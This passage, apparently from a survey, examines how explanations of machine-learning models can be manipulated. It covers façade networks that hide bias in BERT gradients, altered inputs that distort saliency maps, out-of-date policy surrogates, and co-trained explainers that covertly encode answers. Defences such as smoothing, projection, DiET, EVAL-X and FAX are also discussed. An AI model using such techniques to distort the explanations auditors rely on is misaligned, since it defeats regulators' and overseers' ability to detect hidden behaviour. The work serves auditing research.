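In some networks, a developer can change the map without relying on gaps in the data. A classifier usually computes one raw score per class, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the input to every score therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged for every input, realistic or not. For example, a lender could add 50 × age to both the "approve" and "refuse" scores. Age would then dominate the map produced by any of the many saliency methods that use the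 gradient of a raw score. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) makes this kind of change to an image network, so that the raw scores depend heavily on one corner of a late layer.

An easy remedy for this trick is to differentiate the probability or the loss instead of the raw score. This does not help in the tax example, because the response to impossible applicants really does differ there.

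### A façade inside a language model

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) manipulated the gradients of text classifiers built on the language model BERT. Training a classifier directly to produce misleading gradients hurt its accuracy, so they trained a second, smaller network, called a façade, to have large gradients on chosen words while giving almost equal probability to every class. Adding the façade's outputs to the original model's hardly changes the answers, but the façade's gradients dominate those of the combined model.

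The two networks can also share one set of weight matrices, each in its own block. The merged model is then the same size as a standard larger version of BERT and runs on the same code. A developer could shuffle the rows and columns to hide the blocks, though Wang and colleagues did not study concealment in depth.

One façade made explanations highlight the first word of the text, whichever word came first. The table shows how often that word ranked highest before and after the merger. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

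| Task | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence | 8.3% → 99.5% | 7.9% → 98.3% | 2.2% → 2.8% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.6% → 98.3% | 1.1% → 97.1% | 0.3% → 2.5% |
| Question answering | 0.5% → 49.0% | 0.4% → 62.7% | 5.6% → 5.6% |
| Surgeon or physician, from a biography | 5.8% → 97.4% | 6.4% → 87.9% | 1.0% → 2.9% |

Accuracy with this façade stayed within about 0.3 points of the original on every task. Wang and colleagues also compared individual predictions on the first two tasks and found that 99 and 98 per cent were identical. A second façade, aimed at common words such as "the" and "of", lowered performance more on question answering, where exact matches fell from 77.0 to 73.4 per cent.

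The biography task resembles the lender's problem. Wang and colleagues heavily biased the training data by removing most biographies of female surgeons and male physicians. In the original model, gender pronouns received 15 per cent more attribution than the average word. After the merger with the common-words façade, they received 56 per cent less. The façade came from the sentiment task, so a developer could reuse one façade to hide biases in other models.

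The manipulation mostly failed against Integrated Gradients. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the method giving equal attributions to any two models whose predictions are equal on all inputs. Plain gradients share that property, so it cannot be the whole reason. A likelier reason is that Integrated Gradients attributions must add up to the change in output along the path, and the façade's output barely changes. But the protection is limited. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the original sentiment model to have small gradients, Integrated Gradients ranked the first word highest 48 per cent of the time. Integrated Gradients also gave misleading explanations for the image networks that Anders and colleagues manipulated.

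### Changing the input instead of the model

A person can also change the input instead of the model. For example, a lender might score applicants by the larger of their income and their savings, again in units of 10,000. An applicant with an income of 5.00 and savings of 4.99 scores 5.00, and the gradient is (1, 0), which attributes the score entirely to income. If each figure changes by 100, to an income of 4.99 and savings of 5.00, the score is still 5.00, but the gradient is (0, 1), which attributes it entirely to savings.

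Most image networks consist of many such switches, called ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the prediction as piecewise linear and the attribution as piecewise constant. A small step across the boundary between two pieces therefore barely changes the output but abruptly changes the explanation.

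Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, turned this into a targeted attack. They drew pairs of photographs at random, computed the explanation map of one, and adjusted the other over a few thousand small steps until its map looked like the first. In one case, a photograph of a dog ended up with the explanation map of a cat. Their loss penalised both distance from the target map and any change in the network's output. They tested six explanation methods with 100 images each on VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. The changes to the images were hardly visible, no image changed class, and the median change in the output was about 0.001.

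To see why this works, consider all the inputs that give the same output as the original. They form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it swings the gradient round. For the income-or-savings rule, the surface is an L-shaped line whose corner lies where the two figures are equal. Dombrowski and colleagues make this precise for networks in which a smooth curve called softplus replaces each ReLU:

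‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| × dist(p, q) ≤ β × C × dist(p, q)

Here p and q are inputs with the same output, n is the gradient scaled to length one, and dist is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface. λ is the surface's largest curvature near p, C depends on the network's weights, and β sets how sharply the softplus bends. As β grows, softplus approaches a ReLU and the bound becomes useless. Two almost identical images can also be far apart along a crumpled surface, so their maps can differ greatly.

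Newer systems have the same weakness. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) make inaudible changes to recordings that distort the explanations of deepfake detectors without changing their verdicts. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports targeted manipulation of explanation maps for CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

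The attacker in these cases is whoever supplies the input. Wang and colleagues consider this unrealistic for a company that wants to mislead a regulator about its own model, since the regulator would choose the inputs. The attack also doesn't change the agent or its training, so it shows how fragile the explainer is but gives little evidence about whether an agent could shape the explanations produced about it.

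### Is the misleading map false?

When someone manipulates the model, it is harder to say whether the explanation is wrong. The gradient of h = x₁ + 10x₂ is (1, 10), which describes the function exactly, since changing x₂ from 0 to 1 raises the output by ten. In every real record x₂ is 0, so h still multiplies it by ten but always gets zero. The gradient misleads only a reader who takes it as an account of h's decisions, because x₂ has never affected one.

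A feature that has never affected the classifier's decisions could start to affect them. Suppose the government cuts the tax rate from 40 to 39 per cent. For the woman with an income of 0.5, 0.4 × income − taxes is now 0.005, and the bank's hidden term adds 5 to her score. Gender can shift the score by only 0.9 either way, so the bank approves both her and a man with the same income. The map that put nearly all the weight on income and taxes explained past refusals poorly, but it was a good guide to how the classifier would behave under a new tax law.

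Researchers have had the same dispute over SHAP. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of the method. Interventional SHAP sets features independently, while the stricter observational SHAP uses only realistic records. Observational SHAP gives g and h identical explanations, and the bank's tax term could not distort its explanations. But it can assign importance to features the model never uses, as it did with the postcode that revealed group membership.

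Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the question. They trained a model of loan default on data from a lending platform, ranked each applicant's features by both versions, and set the top features to their average values one by one. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster, which is what an applicant seeking a loan would want. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking identified more of those 40, which would suit a biologist, who cares about the genes and has little interest in one particular model of them.

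*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) argues that observational Shapley values are true to the model, not only to the data. It splits each value into a feature's direct effect and its effect through related features. It still favours interventional values in court, where the model itself is in question, and observational values in a hospital.

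That preference for the courtroom depends on the model being honest. With the bank's tax term, interventional SHAP would give many refused applicants what amounts to advice to pay less tax on the same income, which none of them can do. An auditor checking whether the bank has discriminated needs to know how the model responds to differences that exist among applicants. But *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) notes that once a model is in use, regulators may also want to know how it handles hypothetical cases, including unrealistic ones. It is a mistake to present the answer to one of these questions as the answer to the other.

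### What ordinary training leaves open

Even when nobody has manipulated a network, much of its gradient can point away from the data. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured this in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, using digit images that they generated from ten known factors so that they could compute the tangent directions exactly. The ratio of the length of the gradient's tangent part to the length of the whole gradient was 0.31 for an ordinary network with over 99 per cent accuracy, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. By Pythagoras, the perpendicular part was about 95 per cent as long as the whole gradient. The tangent share rose quickly early in training, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely.

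Better accuracy does not solve the problem. Bordt and colleagues construct a classification task on which an ideal classifier makes no errors, yet its gradient is perpendicular to the data at almost half of all points. A small network trained in the ordinary way showed the same pattern in simulation.

Training can thus distort a gradient map without anyone intending it, but the distortion isn't directed toward a particular result, just as a model's errors on impossible applicants aren't. Anders and colleagues describe the perpendicular components of an ordinary network's gradient as essentially random. To get a map that showed the number 42, or one that left out gender, someone had to write the target into the loss or choose the extra term.

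Since gradients can change so much without affecting behaviour, it is puzzling that ordinary saliency maps look sensible at all. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's raw scores also encode an implicit model of what images in each class look like, and that the gradient reflects this model. In their experiments on small photographs, maps became clearer when they trained a network to match the distribution of images more closely, and worse when they trained it to match less closely. If they are right, a map may look convincing because of what the network has learned about images in general, even if it shows little about how the network tells the classes apart.

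### Smoothing

The bound of Dombrowski and colleagues suggests a way to protect explanations against altered inputs. An analyst can copy the network, replace every ReLU in the copy with a low-β softplus, and compute the explanation from the copy. The original network still makes the decisions. In the income-or-savings example with β = 1, the two applicants' gradients differ only slightly, at (0.5025, 0.4975) and (0.4975, 0.5025). On manipulated photographs, lowering β recovered the original explanation. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but required 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. Both methods were substantially harder to fool than unsmoothed ones, even when the attacker knew about the smoothing and attacked it directly.

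The smoothed map describes a slightly different function. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) treats such methods as explanations of a smooth surrogate. For the applicant with an income of 5.00 and savings of 4.99, the map gives about equal weight to both, although saving another 50 would not change the score. The map is arguably a better summary of what matters for applicants in roughly this position than the exact gradient is.

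Smoothing can fail completely on a manipulated model. The model h is a plane with no curvature to remove, so its smoothed gradient is still (1, 10). The same is true of the tax example. On most tasks, the façade distorted SmoothGrad's explanations almost as much as those from the plain gradient.

### Projection onto tangent directions

Anders and colleagues propose discarding the part of the gradient that is perpendicular to the data. This leaves (1, 0) for both g and h. More generally, two models that agree on the whole manifold have identical projected gradients. In the tax example, the original and the manipulated classifier both have projected gradients of about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes, so the discrimination is visible again. The small figure for taxes is a side effect of the projection, since the original classifier did not use taxes.

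The analyst has to estimate the tangent directions from data. For the digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface to each image's nearest neighbours. The photographs in CIFAR10 were too different from each other for that, so the researchers trained autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images, and the procedure took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They expect larger images to be a serious challenge and leave text to future work. They also trained networks specifically to manipulate the projected maps, but these maps were considerably more robust than ordinary maps, even after the researchers more than doubled the weight on the manipulation.

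An attribution map can look cleaner without being more faithful to the model. In a user study by Bordt and colleagues, participants judged the tangent part of an attribution to be more structured than the perpendicular part in 580 of 600 comparisons. But a random vector, which has nothing to do with the model, also looks structured after projection. Bordt and colleagues therefore treat alignment with the data as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation.

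Projection also assumes that features vary continuously, but group membership is either 0 or 1. A lender could replace −2 × group in its formula with −2 × (3 × group² − 2 × group³). The bracket equals 0 when group is 0 and 1 when group is 1, so every decision stays the same. Its derivative is zero at both values, so the gradient assigns group membership no weight for any applicant, and projection cannot restore that weight. LIME and SHAP would still reveal the penalty, because they compare the outputs at 0 and 1 instead of measuring a slope.

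### Retraining a copy of the model

In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) explain a model's output by the pixels that a learned mask keeps, rather than by the original model's gradient map. Their method, Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), starts with a copy of the model and a mask that keeps every pixel, then alternates between two steps. The first reduces the mask to as few pixels as possible while preserving the copy's output when a uniform colour replaces the rest. The second trains the copy to give the same output on masked and full images, and to match the original model on full images.

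Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET on two datasets, using models manipulated with Heo, Joo and Moon's 2019 method. This method trains a classifier so that its gradient highlights the top left corner of every image, with no loss of accuracy. One dataset contained digits on cluttered backgrounds, where a correct explanation would highlight the main digit. The other contained chest X-rays, and the researchers had added a faint patch of noise to every healthy image. When they moved the patch to the pneumonia images, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to zero, which confirmed that it relied on the patch.

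The table shows the overlap between each explanation and the correct region, where 1 is a perfect match. GradCAM uses gradients to weight the activity of a late layer, and FullGrad also uses gradients.

| Method | Digits, ordinary model | Digits, manipulated | X-rays, ordinary model | X-rays, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| FullGrad | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
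| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| GradCAM | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Plain gradient | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

DiET performed far better under attack than the other methods, although its overlap on the X-rays fell by almost a quarter. Several of the other methods had barely found the patch even in the ordinary network, so their scores of zero are little evidence about the effect of manipulation. The attack targeted gradients, and Bhalla and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about DiET and trained against it.

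An auditor would need access to the model and its training data, though a smaller sample of that data may be enough. On the digits, with an ordinary model and a mask that hid 90 per cent of the pixels, 1,500 unlabelled images gave nearly the same accuracy as the full training set.

The explanation describes the retrained copy, which is a kind of surrogate for the manipulated model. The copies agreed with the manipulated models on 97 to 100 per cent of images, but this doesn't show that they compute the same thing, since g and h agree on all their data and still compute different things. Wang and colleagues raise the same difficulty about removing a façade by further training. If the explanation changes afterwards, an auditor cannot tell whether the training exposed a manipulation or altered how the model decides. They recommend using several explanation methods that differ as much as possible,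 since misleading gradients do not affect LIME or SHAP, but they leave open whether a single model could produce misleading explanations under all of them.

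## Simple stand-ins for a reinforcement-learning policy

The loan agent scores each application separately, and its decisions do not affect who applies next. An agent trained by *reinforcement learning* makes a sequence of decisions, each of which affects the situations it meets later. At every step, it observes a *state*, such as the layout of a game, takes an action, and may receive a reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over a whole run, called an *episode*.

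A decision tree can serve as a surrogate for a reinforcement-learning policy, but the agent's actions largely determine which states an analyst can record as examples. This gives the agent an influence over its surrogate that the loan agent lacks.

### Distilling a policy into a decision tree

Researchers call fitting such a surrogate *distillation*. The obvious method is to record the action the policy chooses in each state it visits, then fit a tree to these pairs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why the tree often acts badly. A single mistake can take it into a state that the policy never visits, where it has no examples to go on and is likely to make more mistakes. If the tree errs in a share ε of the states the policy visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error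 rate of 1 per cent and 100 steps, the worst case is 100 mistakes, compared with the one expected if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes.

Their solution, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), also collects the states that the imitator reaches. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted it to decision trees in a method called VIPER. The basic loop has five steps:

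1. The policy acts for a number of episodes, and the analyst collects the states it visits.
2. The analyst labels each state with the policy's action.
3. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to the labelled states.
4. The tree acts in the policy's place, and the analyst collects the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
5. The analyst labels the new states with the policy's actions, adds them to the old ones, and fits a new tree to the whole collection.

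The analyst repeats the last two steps many times and keeps the best tree. If f(s) is the policy's action in state s and g(s) is the tree's, the loop aims to minimise the *imitation loss*:

L(g) = average of [1 if g(s) ≠ f(s), otherwise 0], over the states s that g visits

For a policy of this kind, fidelity usually means action agreement:

F(g, f) = visited states where g(s) = f(s) ÷ all visited states

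Fidelity is one minus the loss when both are measured on the same states. But DAgger is meant to produce an imitator that can act alone, so its loss is measured on the states that the tree visits. Someone who wants to understand the policy needs to know how well the tree agrees with it in the states that the policy visits.

Both formulas count every disagreement equally, though some mistakes lose far more reward than others. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which one candidate almost always agrees with the policy but gets no reward because it errs in the one state that matters. Another disagrees in a large share of states and gets almost the full reward. VIPER therefore weights each state by the policy's expected reward from there minus the expected reward after the worst available action. With these weights, it produced trees that played a simplified version of the video game Pong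 perfectly with under 1,000 nodes, about a tenth of the size of DAgger's trees.

Bastani and colleagues wanted to run the tree in place of the neural network, because researchers can prove properties of a tree that they cannot feasibly prove of a network. The tree then describes the system exactly, since it makes the decisions, but if the network still makes them, the tree is only a description of the network and may be wrong.

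### How a surrogate goes out of date

Suppose a warehouse robot spends 95 per cent of its time in the aisles and 5 per cent in the loading yard. A decision tree chooses the same action as the robot's policy in every aisle state and a different action in every yard state. The tree's fidelity is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0, or 95 per cent.

The policy then continues to learn. It used to reverse out of the yard immediately, but now it drives forward to collect parcels there. Each visit lasts about eight times as long, so the robot now spends 30 per cent of its time in the yard. In the aisles, the policy acts exactly as before. The tree has not changed, and in the yard it still gives the action "wait", which matches neither the policy's old action nor its new one. The tree's fidelity has therefore fallen to 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0, or 70 per cent, though nobody has tampered with the policy, the tree or the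 measurement.

Fidelity can also rise without the tree becoming more accurate. If the policy learned to avoid the yard altogether, the tree would score 100 per cent and still be wrong about every yard state. A single average hides this, so an analyst would do better to report agreement separately for the aisles and the yard.

In this example, training has made the explanation less accurate, even though the explanation itself hasn't changed. An out-of-date tree can fail to show an improvement in the policy as easily as a new fault.

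VIPER assumes that the policy does not change over time, which Bastani and colleagues consider usually true in practice. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the stability hypothesis and point out that a policy still in training may change with every interaction. They suggest waiting until training ends or freezing the policy's parameters. But the task must also stay the same. If the warehouse started sending all its deliveries through the yard, even a frozen policy would spend more time there, and the tree's fidelity would fall in the same way.

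The problem is harder to notice when readers never see the tree. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use DAgger to distil a policy into a decision tree, find the path that leads to the action in question, and give that path to a language model to describe. When an engineer in a search-and-rescue game moves east, the language model describes the move as exploration if the path checks only for unexplored rooms, or as clearing the way to victims if it checks for rubble. People who read these explanations predicted the agent's later actions more accurately. But the reasons come from the tree, which Zhang and colleagues distil only once per agent. If the policy changes afterwards, the language model will explain the policy's new actions just as fluently using the old rules.

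### Agreement and performance in recent tests

Even with a fixed policy, a surrogate's fidelity is a poor guide to how well it performs. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) tested surrogates of agents that play the Atari games MsPacman and RoadRunner. They trained the agents with three standard algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C.

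SILVER fits its surrogates to states where the policy seems to be on the border between two actions. It computes SHAP values for each recorded state and sorts the states into as many clusters as there are actions. For every pair of clusters, it picks a state about equally far from both centres and records the policy's action there. This gives 36 training examples for the nine actions in MsPacman and 153 for the 18 in RoadRunner, which is very little data for a game.

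*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) dropped the border states and fitted surrogates to every state the policy visited. It also added LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Liu and colleagues had earlier tested several surrogates on the strategy game StarCraft II. The table compares agreement with performance in pairs of cases from the three studies.

| Study | Game and policy | Surrogate | Agreement | Performance |
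|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and Zhao | MsPacman, PPO | Logistic regression | 82.9% | Noticeably worse than the policy |
| Qian and Zhao | RoadRunner, DQN | Decision tree | 54.7% | Slightly better than the policy |
| Qian and colleagues | LunarLander, DQN | Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% of the policy's reward |
| Qian and colleagues | LunarLander, DQN | Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% of the policy's reward |
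| Liu and colleagues | StarCraft II, eight marines | VIPER tree | 76.5% | Won 0.7% of games |
| Liu and colleagues | StarCraft II, eight marines | Support vector machine | 76.9% | Won 78.8% of games |

The StarCraft II results are the clearest, because the two surrogates agree with the policy equally often, but one wins more than a hundred times as many games as the other. The agreement rate doesn't show which decisions a surrogate gets wrong. A disagreement may be harmless if both actions lead to the same result, which is common in a game with 18 controls, or it may lose the game.

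ReShap treats reward as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary one. That makes sense for choosing a surrogate to run in the policy's place, but not for choosing an explanation. The logistic regression that earned nearly twice the policy's reward in LunarLander must have made different decisions that affected the reward, so it could mislead someone trying to learn why the original agent landed badly.

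High agreement can also be trivial. In both Atari games, the A2C policy in ReShap chose the same action in every recorded state, 173,506 of them in MsPacman. The distilled tree was a single leaf containing that action, so it agreed with the policy in every recorded state but gave no information about why the policy had settled on that action. An analyst can guard against this by comparing a surrogate's fidelity with the share of states in which the policy takes its most common action. If the warehouse robot drives forward in 80 per cent of states, a tree that always gives "forward" has a fidelity of 80 per cent.

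A good score may not apply to the tree that people read. ReShap's published trees are cut to three levels for legibility, but Qian and colleagues measured fidelity and reward on the full trees. The Atari trees also split on features that a neural network extracted from the screen. A typical SILVER rule tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, and nobody knows what feature 12 represents. In LunarLander, the features are physical quantities such as vertical speed, so readers can understand the rules.

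The SILVER study asked 30 people, and the ReShap study 50, to work out an action from the MsPacman tree. An answer was correct if it matched the tree's action, so the task measured whether people could follow the tree, not whether they understood the policy.

Liu and colleagues tried to improve agreement by penalising disagreement in the reward that guides the extraction. On a small StarCraft II map, this raised the agreement of decision trees from 66 per cent with VIPER to 89 per cent. On the map with eight marines, it rose only from 77 to 79 per cent, so a decision tree may be unable to represent some policies well.

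### Saliency maps and changes to the game

Researchers had found a similar gap between explanation and behaviour with saliency maps. Some maps for game-playing agents are computed from gradients, while others are made by blurring part of the screen or hiding an object and measuring how much the network's output changes. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested what people had concluded from such maps by changing the game.

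In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often clear a narrow tunnel through the wall. The maps highlighted these tunnels, which suggested that the agents had learned to aim at them. If so, moving the tunnel sideways should move the highlighting with it. Instead, the highlighting became weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

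The second game was Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, usually because it died early, but the highlighting on the score hardly changed. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in highlighting ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. This is the reverse of what manipulated gradients can do, which is alter a map without changing behaviour.

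Neither 1,000 recorded frames nor experiments that moved the enemies showed a substantial relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its prominence in the maps, although enemies had seemed to become more prominent as they approached.

Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents in 11 earlier papers that relied on saliency maps. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot establish them. Their tests covered two games and one training algorithm, so they do not show how often such claims are false. No one had shaped these agents to mislead, but people still read more into the maps than they showed.

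### Running the policy itself

An analyst can avoid a surrogate's errors by checking the policy's own actions in other states. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this systematically. The user first describes each state as a list of factors, such as a taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. Two states are neighbours if they differ by one unit in one factor. The search starts from the state in question and checks the policy's action in each neighbour. It continues outwards through every state where the action stays the same and stops wherever the action changes.

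The search finds the *robustness region*, which is the connected set of states in which the policy takes the same action, and the *minimal counterfactuals*, which are the closest states in which it takes a different one. Both are exact because every entry comes from the policy.

Elashkin and Grumberg applied the method to a simple taxi game at three points in training. In one state, the taxi is at the passenger's location and should pick them up. The untrained policy drove into a wall, and its region was a jumble of nine states. Halfway through training and at the end, the policy picked up the passenger, and the region contained three states that differed only in the destination. The action changed when the taxi or the passenger was moved but not when the destination changed, as it should.

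In another state, the taxi had to drive to the passenger. The half-trained policy drove the wrong way, and its region contained only the starting state. The fully trained policy drove the right way throughout a region of 125 states. An analyst can repeat the search on each new version of the policy, so the explanation doesn't have to go out of date as the warehouse tree did.

To interpret the size of a region, however, a reader must already know which actions should depend on small details. Elashkin and Grumberg treat a small region as a sign of precision for picking up a passenger but of confusion for driving. The results also depend on which factors the user chose. An exact search takes longer as the region grows, so the paper offers a shorter version that stops at the nearest counterfactuals. The method covers only environments with discrete states and policies that always choose the same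 action in a given state.

### What inherently faithful tools can tell

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool as *inherently faithful* if running the model can settle whether the tool's central claim is true, and if the tool reports the result of that run. One example is a state editor, which changes part of a state and returns the policy's new action. A counterfactual search also qualifies if it runs the policy on each candidate before accepting it. SHAP does not qualify, because it infers importance from intermediate calculations.

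Their system, FAX, uses these tools to check explanations that a language model writes about a separate policy. The language model drafts an explanation with help from several tools, including SHAP, splits the draft into claims, and tests the doubtful ones with up to three queries each. Suppose the language model writes that the policy made a stone pickaxe because it planned to gather iron. FAX can remove the iron from the state and run the policy again. If the action stays the same, FAX treats the claim as refuted and drops or rewrites it in the final explanation.

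Kim and colleagues tested FAX on three policies for Crafter, an open-world survival game. One policy had learned to seek diamonds, another to hoard items, and a third to avoid attacking monsters. For each explanation, a language model made five predictions about the policy's actions in edited states, and the researchers ran the policy to check them. On average, 46 per cent of the predictions were correct with FAX, compared with 20 per cent for the best alternative. A version that reconsidered and rewrote the draft explanation without testing its claims reached 18 per cent, so the improvement did not come from rewriting.

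More than half of the predictions still failed. The comparison may also favour FAX somewhat, because each explanation determines its own test questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation describing a few simple, already tested behaviours may get easier questions. They did not test whether the explanations helped human readers.

According to Kim and colleagues, an inherently faithful tool shows what the policy does in a particular edited state, but it does not prove that a factor was the only cause of the action or that the same rule holds elsewhere. The analyst must also be able to query the policy and edit its input in a meaningful way.

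A test of this kind can reject a true claim. Suppose the warehouse robot stops for either a red light or an obstacle, and it now faces both. It will stay still if the analyst removes only one of them. By the standard that FAX applies, each test would refute the claim that the removed factor mattered. The analyst has to remove both together to see that both factors matter.

Edited states can also be off-distribution. Only 404 of the 500 states in the taxi game are reachable, and a STACHE region can include unreachable ones.

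The classifier built to fool LIME could use its detector to catch an unrealistic edit and then apply the innocuous rule. But if an analyst changes only the refused applicant's group membership, the form still describes a plausible applicant. The biased rule should then still apply and turn the refusal into an approval, which would expose the discrimination that LIME missed.

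## Explainers trained together with the model they explain

When an explainer is trained together with the model that uses its explanations, each adapts to the other. Training can therefore produce explanations that the model can use but that give a reader no information. An analyst who doubts a surrogate can check it by running the policy, which does not depend on the surrogate, but a co-trained explainer has no independent model to check it against.

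### The selector and the predictor

Most co-trained explainers follow the design of Lei and colleagues, in which a *selector* (their generator) picks part of the input and a *predictor* (their encoder) makes a prediction from that part alone. Training rewards both when the prediction is accurate.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the joint objective in a form that covers several popular methods. Training maximises the average, over examples and selections, of

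log q(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s)

Here x is the input and y is its correct label. The selection s marks each feature as kept or hidden, and m(x, s) is the input with every hidden feature replaced by a blank. The probability that the predictor assigns to the correct label is q. R is a penalty that usually counts the selected features, and λ sets its weight. INVASE and L2X, two well-known methods, differ mainly in how they limit the selection. INVASE penalizes each selected feature, while L2X fixes a maximum number in advance. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) applies the design to reinforcement learning, training explanation masks jointly with policies.

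The predictor never receives the hidden features, but the selector's choice of what to pass on can depend on all of them, which makes encoding possible.

### How a code can beat an honest explanation

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. Suppose a text always determines which of two labels is correct. The selector passes on only the first word when the label is 0 and only the last word when it is 1. Hidden words leave blanks, so the predictor can see the selected word's position and get every label right, whatever the word is. The selection is short and sufficient to recover the prediction, but it explains nothing. Yu, Chang and colleagues call this *degeneration*, and it is a form of encoding.

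The joint objective rewards such a code. Suppose that a selector and predictor learn to reproduce the loan agent's decisions from a form with five fields: income, debt, group, age and years in the job. A faithful selection has to include income, debt and group, since the agent's formula uses all three. The predictor can then give the correct decision probability 1 every time, so the first term of the objective is log 1 = 0. With λ = 0.1, the total is −0.3. If the selector instead passes on age for every refusal and years in the job for every approval, the predictor does equally well and the total is −0.1. Passing on nothing for refusals and one field for approvals scores higher still, at −0.05 if the lender approves half of the applicants. Longer or more effective training would therefore make encoding more likely.

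Jethani and colleagues prove a general version. The selector picks at most one feature at the optimum if three conditions hold:

- The input fully determines the label.
- There are no more classes than features.
- The penalty rises with every feature selected.

The proof works by counting the available codes. There are C(D, 0) + C(D, 1) + … + C(D, n) ways to select at most n features out of D, where C(D, i) is the number of ways to choose exactly i. Each selection can serve as the code for one class. With n = 1 there are D + 1 selections, enough for any number of classes up to D. The loan decisions, with two outcomes and five fields, meet all three conditions.

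Many real labels are uncertain. For example, whether an applicant will repay can't be determined from the application form. Jethani and colleagues extend the argument to such cases by letting each possible selection stand for a probability instead of a class. There are 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 ways to select up to two of the five fields, so the selector could communicate 16 levels of default risk without the predictor using any value on the form.

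### Classifying digits from one pixel

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on the MNIST digits and let its selector pass only one pixel per image to the predictor. Together, the two classified 96.0 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 97.8 per cent for a network given the whole image.

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Choosing one of them can carry log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, while naming one of ten digits needs only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. The selector could reserve 78 pixels for each digit. It can therefore classify the image itself and pass on the answer through the location of the pixel it chooses, whatever that pixel's brightness.

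To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, which trains a separate evaluator on images in which each pixel has a 50 per cent chance of being hidden, regardless of what the image shows. The pattern of hidden pixels then carries no information about the digit, so the evaluator has no code to learn. With perfect training, it would give the true probability of each label given the visible pixels. A fresh network trained on the selector's own choices would not work as a check, because it could learn the same code.

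The table compares the accuracy of each method's own predictor with the evaluator's accuracy on the same selections. Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X as a remedy, and they built BASE-X, a jointly trained version, for comparison.

| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

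With L2X's selections, the evaluator's accuracy was little more than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The exact figure is less reliable than it looks, because the evaluator was trained on images with about 392 visible pixels and almost certainly none with only one. But the conclusion does not depend on the evaluator, since the brightness of one pixel alone could not distinguish ten digits with 96 per cent accuracy.

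An explainer can score low on EVAL-X without encoding the prediction in the features it selects. INVASE, for example, selected nearly the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation. BASE-X shows clearer signs of encoding, since it signalled some ones and sevens by selecting a few pixels or none.

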